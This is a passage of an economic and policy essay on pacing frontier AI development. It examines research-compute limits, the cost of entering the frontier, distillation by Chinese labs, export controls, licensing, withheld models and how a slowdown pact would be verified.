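Recent history is closer to the right-hand column. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Halving today's pace would therefore return the leaders to roughly their pace before April 2024. Reaching the frontier was not getting cheaper then, as GPT-4's price shows, presumably because efficiency was also improving more slowly. But that period is a poor guide to a deliberate slowdown, in which companies may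 choose which research to stop.

Their choice would depend on what the agreement limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under this rule, a company could keep looking for cheaper ways to reach the limit, and some of what it learned would leak.

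A limit on loss might not keep g down either. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models that had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, because later training improved them so much. Kaplan would prefer to test finished models. That would close this loophole, but companies could still make training cheaper.

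Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. That would slow the search for efficiency as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a formula that lets us estimate by how much:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

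If the leaders halved their research compute and kept the same researchers, progress would continue at 73% of its former speed, and *a* would fall from 6 to about 3.7. To halve the speed of progress, they would have to cut research compute by almost 80%. Kaplan thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which also suggests that limiting it would slow the leaders. Fewer ideas would leak to outsiders, but they could continue their own research unless the limit also covered them.

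Gundlach and colleagues raise another possibility, that efficiency improved mainly because developers trained ever larger models, which let them benefit from methods that work best at scale. If so, limiting the size of training runs would reduce *a* even if researchers carried on as before.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the leaders' research goes into efficiency. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they allocate their compute. Detailed enough figures would help outsiders tell whether a slowdown was reducing *a* or only *g*.

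### What a training run leaves out

To produce a frontier model, a company would need researchers, data and a lot of compute to test ideas that mostly fail, in addition to the money for one frontier training run.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That spending would pay for more than sixty training runs of 10²⁶ operations at $140 million each, but most of it probably went on other things, such as experiments and serving customers.

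These costs weaken the effect of cheaper training. Suppose a newcomer needs $1 billion for the final run and $4 billion for everything else. If the frontier stood still and only the final run became cheaper, the total would fall from $5 billion to $4.17 billion after a year and would never go below $4 billion.

Some of the other costs would fall too. A newcomer needs fewer experiments than the leader did because it knows the goal is possible and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. Better algorithms reduce how much data a model needs, although Pilz and colleagues warn that a company with exclusive access to good data could gain a large advantage. Researchers who know the leaders' methods remain expensive, and they would probably cost more if several newcomers tried to hire them at once.

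The compute needed to serve customers is expensive, but it is a smaller barrier to entry than its cost suggests, because a company that rents chips by the month can stop if it fails to attract customers. It can't recover what it has spent on experiments and training. Long-term data centre contracts fall in between, since the company may be able to transfer them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, but these reflect how much the company hopes to grow, not the cost of reaching today's frontier.

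Efficiency gains also reduce what an entrant can earn. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. If the leaders stopped improving their models, a newcomer could match them cheaply, but so could its competitors, and customers would soon pay very little for a model of that quality.

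### How many companies are at the frontier?

There is no agreed count of frontier developers, because the number depends on how far behind the best model a company can be and still qualify. At the end of 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other, or a little over four months of progress. They came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. On the same scale, xAI's Grok 4 was about three months behind OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was no longer its newest model, was more than eight months behind. In late 2026, nostalgebraist wrote that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI and "become the frontier".

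The four companies whose leaders endorsed pacing are the most obvious candidates for a list, though some may not belong on it. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), Siegler thought Google had fallen behind again and noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon seemed content to let others lead, although both companies still had teams working on advanced models.

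In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expected the number of leading developers to stay small. They argued that economies of scale and scope could push the industry towards greater concentration, despite the fierce competition at the time. The leaders' race adds to this pressure because it works like an endogenous sunk cost, one that rises with what the leaders choose to spend. A slowdown would relieve some of that pressure.

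Microsoft and Amazon would then be among the most likely entrants. They have the money, the chips and many of the researchers, so a fall in training costs from $1 billion to $354 million would hardly matter to them. They might care more that a new model would stay competitive for longer. But both own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, and those stakes would lose value if another strong competitor reduced the two companies' profits.

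An entrant also has to consider how the leaders would respond to its arrival. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Anthropic planned to sell another 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). If the leaders went back to racing, the cost of staying at the frontier could again triple every year. A newcomer that had paid $354 million to catch up would then need about $1.1 billion for its next model and $3.2 billion for the one after that, if it trained one a year. It would therefore need to believe that the slowdown would continue after it entered.

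## How far does distillation lower the cost of entry?

A newcomer can save some of this money through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can bring a company close to the leaders for much less than they spent, but does little to help it pass them.

### How it works

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In its original sense, a weaker model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a stronger one (the teacher) gives to each possible output. Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal only the text it writes, so a rival has to work from that. It generally takes four steps:

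1. It collects a large set of questions and tasks and sends them to the teacher.
2. It throws away the bad answers, such as code that fails a test.
3. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, which developers call supervised fine-tuning.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever scored well.

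Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. The case appears in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

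Commercial developers use far more data. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts and says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. Copiers also want the teacher model's reasoning, not just its final answers, so they look for ways around the measures that hide the reasoning. Lambert says that a smaller model often works better as a teacher than the strongest one, and that the leading open projects have had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers.

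### What a student learns

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each word.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME, competition maths (%) | MATH, easier maths (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) |
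|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored within 5 points of R1 on the easier maths test but more than 20 points below it on the other two tests. The science questions depend more on knowledge, and a small model can store less of it. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, have the same weakness.

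The savings therefore depend on which abilities the copier wants. Epoch AI finds that the students needed several times less compute to reach a given science score, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given score on the easier maths. It guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy.

Some newer experiments use on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates its own answers and the teacher model scores each word. This requires the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a company copying its own model or an open-weight one. It is much harder with a rival's closed model.

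In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher was a version of the student that had been through reinforcement learning, which had raised its score on programming tasks by 7.55 points. The students recovered 85% of that gain on average, finishing about a point below the teacher. One of them earned credit on as many tasks as the teacher, but only 80% of its programs compiled, compared with 95% of the teacher's. Somebody still had to pay for the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

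*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) also finds that teachers with the same origin as the student usually work better, which limits what a company can get from a rival's model. But the experiments suggest that skills are hard to confine to one subject, since students that practised only on code or science questions generally improved at maths as well.

A student model that is already good may gain less from distillation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained students of different sizes to match a teacher's probabilities. On olympiad problems, the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 4.3 points, and one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6. A student with 4 billion gained nothing, although it was solving only 48% of the problems, and one with 8 billion lost a point. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so the result is only weak evidence about what happens when a large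 company copies a leader.

### What the copier still has to pay for

The model answers themselves are cheap. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. At $15 per million tokens, 4 billion would cost $60,000 and 100 billion would cost $1.5 million.

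The copier also needs a capable model to train, which it usually has to build itself. It then needs tasks for the model to practise on and a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the first round of fine-tuning as the start of a long process, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can teach a model to reason well in many settings. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

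In the earlier example, a newcomer needed $1 billion for its final training run and $4 billion for everything else. If distillation cuts only the cost of the final run by a factor of three, the total falls from $5 billion to $4.33 billion. If it cuts all costs by that factor, the total falls to $1.67 billion. The actual figure is probably in between, since a copier can skip some experiments but not all of them.

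### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax collected 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use on their own models, but it objects to rivals breaking its terms of service to do it.

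In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "core" of how these companies develop AI.

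The advisory says that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI's database. That was well after R1's release, so they could have helped only with later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The advisory also says that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to matter. It appeared around 9 June 2026, and British and American government testers had published results for K3 by 23 July. That left Moonshot a few weeks at most to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result.

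Reuters found a similar disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said the US government considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

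Independent writers mostly side with the developers. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that a leader's answers are very useful for getting a model started on reasoning, but Chinese companies would not slow down much without them. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

The public evidence shows roughly how many answers the companies collected, but it can't show how much worse their models would have been without them, which is the point in dispute. The companies could test this by training a model without the copied data, but they have little reason to publish the result.

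Distillation may help newcomers most. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for Chinese labs, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

Newcomers outside China also use distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, trained its Inkling model from scratch but used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the fine-tuning. This was legal because K2.5 is open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, adds that well-known American developers now build products on Chinese open models. An entrant can therefore learn from the leaders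 indirectly, through open models.

### How far behind are they?

Nobody can directly measure how close copying brings a company to the frontier. The closest proxy is the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models (most of the best open-weight models are Chinese). Researchers usually measure this gap by taking an open model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it.

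*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 tests, and Epoch AI uses its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only skills useful for cyberattacks, as does the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measure | Date | Gap |
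|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Tests with public questions | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cyberattack skills, Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cyberattack skills, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

Results on the private tests suggest that the general indexes overstate the performance of open models. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not. The gap between open and closed models in everyday work may be larger still, because the big closed developers have more customers to learn from. On the other hand, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower their scores.

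All these figures leave out models that the leaders have built but not released. The figures also change from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because no better open model had appeared.

A model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release on Raschka's index. But in a July test of cyberattack skills, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026, as reported in Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

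It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's range was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had narrowed the gap by July. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had stayed about the same since July. But Stewart reports that it widened slightly on Epoch AI's index between October 2025 and May 2026, and on the 17 tests it has grown since R1 came out.

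Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap between open models and the leading ones moves in cycles. A leader pulls ahead with a breakthrough, and then the others work out how it was done. The researchers find that open models have taken half as long to catch up after each breakthrough as after the one before, but they count only three breakthroughs: early scaling, reasoning and agents.

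Extending such trends is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) drew a line through the scores on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would disappear on 3 December, the date for which Raschka's figure is 93 days. Dborin did not take the projection seriously, because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed just under five months.

Whether distillation has already added frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as one. If four months behind is close enough, Moonshot now counts on the general indexes but not on the private tests.

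### When the leaders slow down

Let G be a copier's gap, measured in months of progress at the leaders' former pace. Each month the leaders add s to it, where s is 1 in a race and 0.5 at half pace. The copier's own research closes r of the gap, and copying closes a fraction c of whatever remains, since there is less to learn from a teacher that is only slightly better. The gap settles where these balance:

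s = r + cG, which means G = (s − r)/c.

The table compares two copiers, both four months behind during a race. One does no research (c = 0.25). The other does research at half the leaders' former pace and copies less (r = 0.5, c = 0.125).

| Leaders' pace | Gap of the pure copier (months of progress) | Gap of the copier that also does research |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 4 |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 2 |
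| Half | 2 | Shrinks towards 0 |
| A quarter | 1 | Passes the leaders after about 9 months |
| Full stop | Shrinks towards 0 | Passes the leaders after about 5½ months |

When the leaders slow down, both copiers get closer, but the pure copier never passes them because it runs out of things to copy. The copier that also does its own research passes them only if that research is faster than theirs (r > s). Copying helps it catch up sooner than it would by research alone, which would take 16 months with the leaders at a quarter of their former pace.

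Distillation may therefore add firms near the frontier without advancing it. That would make it less of a threat to a slowdown than the independent outsider in the earlier calculation, which overtook the leaders no matter how little they slowed.

The model slightly understates what copying can achieve. The American agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each leading AI model. A student that combined those abilities could be better overall than any one of its teachers, but it would still have to find the next breakthrough itself.

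Copiers also make discoveries of their own. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. Epoch AI points out that a shortage of compute gives such companies a strong reason to look for savings, but it expects the companies with the most compute to innovate faster because testing an idea at scale takes a lot of compute. The companies with the most compute can also learn from anything the others publish.

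Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives a rough idea of r. A developer with as many researchers as a leader but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace. The leaders could then slow to half their former pace and stay ahead, but not to a quarter. A copier that got more compute or hired more researchers during the slowdown would pass them sooner.

A firm that never builds a more capable model than the leaders can still do harm by spreading capabilities they have already developed. AISI warns that once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the model. In AISI's newest tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

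### The leaders' reason to invest

Distillation also weakens the barrier that the leaders' research creates, because a copier does not have to match their spending. In the earlier example, that is the spending of four firms that compete in research for a market worth €1,000 million a year.

Suppose a copier spends a third as much as a leader, but its product attracts customers as if it had spent nine-tenths as much. Each leader then gains less from its research, because some of that research also improves the copy. The table shows what happens if the leaders adjust their spending and every firm still pays €10 million a year in other entry costs.

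| Number of copiers | Research per leader (€ million a year) | Profit per leader (€ million a year) | Profit per copier (€ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 234 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 192 | 3 | 106 |
| 2 | 163 | 1 | 88 |
| 3 | 141 | −1 | 75 |

With two copiers in the market, each leader spends 30% less on research than it did at first. A third copier would find entry very profitable, but the leaders would then lose money, and one of them would eventually leave. Cheap copying could therefore slow progress at the frontier without any agreement among firms, by replacing firms that do research with firms that mostly follow.

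Cloutier and colleagues describe a similar fear among investors that customers will stop paying the leaders' prices if open models stay nearly as good at a fraction of the cost. So far the leaders do not seem to be investing less. Stewart reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, when the best open models could already do many of the same tasks.

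One reason may be that the market is growing fast, whereas the example holds its size fixed. Another is that the copies arrive months late, and many customers evidently pay to have the best model in the meantime. Slower progress would shrink that advantage. At half the pace, the pure copier in the model is two months of progress behind instead of four, so its customers give up less by choosing the cheaper product.

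## Can the number of frontier developers be held down, and at what price?

A slowdown that brings more developers to the frontier can last only if something keeps them out or slows them down too. Governments can restrict chips or require licences, and the leaders can withhold their best models and keep their methods secret. Each barrier stops some developers but hardly affects others, and most weaken as training gets cheaper.

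### Chips

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, calls chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. American companies design the most capable chips, and the US government limits what they may sell to China. Tarun Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

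Export controls can stop developers that high chip prices or low profits would not deter. A government that wants a frontier model for strategic reasons may be willing to pay almost anything for chips, but its money is little use if nobody is allowed to sell them to it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model sixfold each year, as in the earlier example. A developer with a ninth of the leader's compute could then train today's best model about 15 months from now. If only half of the progress in methods reached that developer, it would need about two and a half years.

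Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that Chinese developers focus on efficiency partly because they lack chips. China is also trying to build nearly all of the chip supply chain at home. Export controls thus encourage work that will eventually make them less effective, although the controls may still gain the United States several years.

Controls also have gaps. A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre, or use distillation to copy a model that somebody else trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic expects the United States to lead by 12 to 24 months if Washington closes the gaps in chip exports and cloud access and acts against distillation. Otherwise, it expects Chinese developers to come close to parity. Anthropic wants these policies, so its forecasts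 are better evidence of what it hopes controls can do than of what they will do.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three chip bills in connection with the annual defence bill. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales to China. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does.

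None of this keeps out Microsoft or Amazon, which have plenty of chips. An American start-up may find chips scarce, but mainly because larger companies have reserved so many.

### Licences

Under a licensing system, a developer needs approval before it trains or releases a powerful model. This would stop even a newcomer that has all the chips it needs, but only if it is within the licensing country's reach. A Chinese company could still publish its model's weights for anyone to download.

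Licences have kept new firms out of other industries. Between 1950 and 1974, the board that regulated American airlines received 79 applications from companies to start scheduled interstate services and granted none of them. The board had to decide whether the public needed another airline, and the existing airlines could argue that the public did not.

A licence that any developer can get by meeting a safety standard is less restrictive, but it still adds to the cost of entry. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that it would cost a leading company about $25 million to do the safety testing that outside groups now do, or 0.1% of a $25 billion training budget. The essay reports that people at AI companies expected most of the cost to come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of the budget.

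The same costs would weigh much more on a small entrant:

| | Share of a $25 billion budget (%) | Share of a $140 million training run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone, $25 million | 0.1 | 18 |
| Testing, staff and delay, $250 million | 1 | 179 |

A smaller developer might need less testing, so the figures in the last column are probably too high. But delay could hurt it more than the table shows, because an established company can sell its previous model while it waits for approval, whereas a newcomer may have nothing to sell.

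Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, because states may need to respond to dangers that Congress has missed. But a newcomer might then have to satisfy many sets of rules, which is easier for a company with a large legal department.

According to Berkowitz, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. This would be stricter than a licence and would hold back the leaders as well as the newcomers.

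### Withheld models

A leader can make copying harder by not selling its best model. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers or use it to speed up their own research.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model it called Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He could think of several good reasons to hold it back. It might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous, or Anthropic might worry that it would accelerate other developers.

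In the earlier model of distillation, a company that only copies stays four months behind the leaders when they race. If the leaders release each model three months after finishing it, that company is seven months behind their best work. If the leaders halve their pace, the three-month delay equals only a month and a half of progress at the racing pace, and the company's total lag falls to three and a half months. Withholding models therefore protects the leaders less when they slow down.

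Withholding models also loses the leaders sales, and each has to trust the others not to release something equally good. A developer that relies on its own research loses little from this. The leaders can also use their withheld models internally to build better ones, so their lead may grow without the public seeing it. A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days limits this only slightly.

### Secret methods

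Secrecy keeps the leaders' efficiency gains from reaching their competitors. It also hides evidence the public would need to judge a slowdown, as METR found when it assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026.

Anthropic let METR see much private information and kept the right to remove any of it from the published assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it, and could freely state its main conclusions about risk. Some of the removed information was hard to describe without revealing it.

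Readers therefore got the conclusions without most of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the conclusions. Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation, which is a good reason for more people to see it.

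*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report in August with what the company wrote privately. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its best estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Both versions are defensible, but the public one sounds more certain that Anthropic had not reached a threshold.

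That threshold matters for a slowdown. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers. We can't tell from this whom the redactions were meant to protect, because a method that helps other developers catch up would make a slowdown harder to maintain and would also lose Anthropic customers. Trusted evaluators can check a secret for the public, but every evaluator who learns it might reveal it, and employees who change jobs take a good deal of knowledge with them.

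### When less compute is enough

Many proposals for controlling AI depend on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a rule has practical advantages because training on that scale has needed a large data centre, which is hard to hide, and because a developer can tell before training starts whether the rule will apply.

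The rule weakens if a developer can build a frontier model with less compute. This may already be happening, since Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The table shows what happens to the threshold if efficiency improves sixfold a year, using the chip speed and price assumed earlier.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Rental cost ($ million) | Chips needed to train it in 90 days |
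|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 140 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 23 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 0.6 | 150 |

To keep covering the same capability, a government would have to lower the threshold every year, and soon it would be inspecting universities and small companies. If it kept the threshold fixed, the threshold would cover fewer and fewer of the models it was worried about. The later figures may be too low, because some methods work poorly at small scale, but the threshold would still have to fall.

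backslashN sees a problem for Plan A, an international agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, developers could publish their discoveries because inspectors would watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If small clusters are enough, publishing the discoveries helps people whom nobody is watching. Another contributor to the same discussion concludes that a pause could not last as long as the plan's designers expected.

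Vladimir Nesov is less worried in his reply. He argues that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is what matters, and that the strongest models may still need more than 10²⁶ operations. This would give a compute rule more time, but efficiency could keep improving.

### Whom would a pacing rule cover?

A rule could instead be based on how much of a company's total compute goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and what data it used. It would then sort the jobs by purpose, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and let an outside auditor check them.

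In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and more than half of its compute then serves customers. By the formula Tadepalli uses, its research would slow to about 58% of its former pace if its researchers and total compute stayed the same.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is secure enough to verify a slowdown. A company could use chips that are missing from its records or label capabilities research as safety work. They argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company with an allowance of 20% could use 26% and speed up its research by about an eighth.

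Their appendices take up how a scheme limited to frontier companies could be scoped. The choice matters because each plausible rule would cover different newcomers:

| Rule applies to a company with | A leader that trains efficiently | A copier with little compute | A cloud company starting frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above 10²⁶ operations | Possibly not | No | Only when it starts such a run |
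| A large amount of research compute | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model within six months of the best | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

Research compute looks like the best test for controlling the pace of the frontier. It covers the cloud company before that company catches up. It leaves out the copier, but this does little harm because a company that only copies can't overtake the leaders. The copier may still spread dangerous capabilities, so rules against misuse should depend on what a model can do.

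A rule that applies only at the frontier lets companies below it move as fast as they like. More companies would then reach the frontier, where each would have to slow down. If each received its own allowance of research compute, the total would rise with every arrival, much as each new German potash mine brought another quota. Twelve companies with equal allowances could do three times as much research as four. To prevent that, the rule would have to divide a fixed total among them, so each newcomer would reduce the existing companies' allowances.

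### Admitting newcomers to the pact

The alternative to keeping newcomers out is to admit them on condition that they slow down too, much as OPEC brought Russia into its oil production cuts in 2016.

A larger pact is harder to verify. Suppose each member has a 5% chance in any year of hiding a forbidden training run from the auditors. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 19% with four members and 46% with twelve. A small member that cheats in a price cartel takes some sales and the others can respond, but one hidden training run could produce an AI model strong enough to change everybody's plans.

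Agreement also becomes harder. A newcomer that has just spent heavily to catch up will want a faster pace than a leader that is comfortably ahead, and it may ask for a larger research allowance to make up for its late start. If each member expects some other company to cheat, they will all value the promise of a slower race less.

The evidence from convicted international cartels is somewhat more encouraging. Among those Levenstein and Suslow studied, the number of members made no clear difference to how long a cartel lasted, and help from a trade association made a voluntary breakup much less likely. A public regulator could give a pacing agreement the same kind of help, and it could impose penalties that a trade association can't. Having many firms is mainly a problem for private agreements, whose members have to punish each other.

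Admission also works only with developers that are willing to join. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, thinks a short slowdown needs only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because Chinese developers are far enough behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, so China would probably have to take part. Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

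### How long does the lead allow?

In his September essay, Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, especially China. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks objected that slowing down lets adversaries without the same concern for safety catch up.

Suppose the leading American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese developers and halve their pace, while the Chinese developers continue at the Americans' former speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. To keep a three-month lead, the American companies would have to speed up again after a year.

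Sacks is therefore right about any slowdown that outlasts the lead, but his objection is weaker against a shorter one. He and Amodei also disagree less about the arithmetic than about whether the time would be used well. A month at half pace shortens the lead by only half a month, which might be worthwhile if safety researchers made good use of the time.

Barriers make a lead last longer by slowing the outsiders. If the outsiders move at a fraction r of the leaders' former pace and the leaders slow to a fraction s of it, a lead of g months lasts g/(r − s) months. The table again uses a nine-month lead and leaders at half their former pace.

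| Outsiders' pace (% of leaders' former pace) | Months until the lead is gone | Delay in frontier progress by then (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 9 |
| 75 | 36 | 18 |
| 60 | 90 | 45 |
| 50 or less | Never | No limit |

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". If the leaders are nine months ahead, gaining that time would require export controls and the other barriers to slow outsiders to somewhere between 69% and 88% of the leaders' former pace. This seems possible but hard to confirm. By Tadepalli's formula, having a ninth of the compute would slow a developer to 37% of the leaders' pace, even if it had as many researchers. Yet Chinese developers have stayed a few months behind for some time, so they must have been improving almost as fast as the leaders. Presumably they made up the difference by copying and by learning from published work, and both would help less if the leaders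 slowed down.

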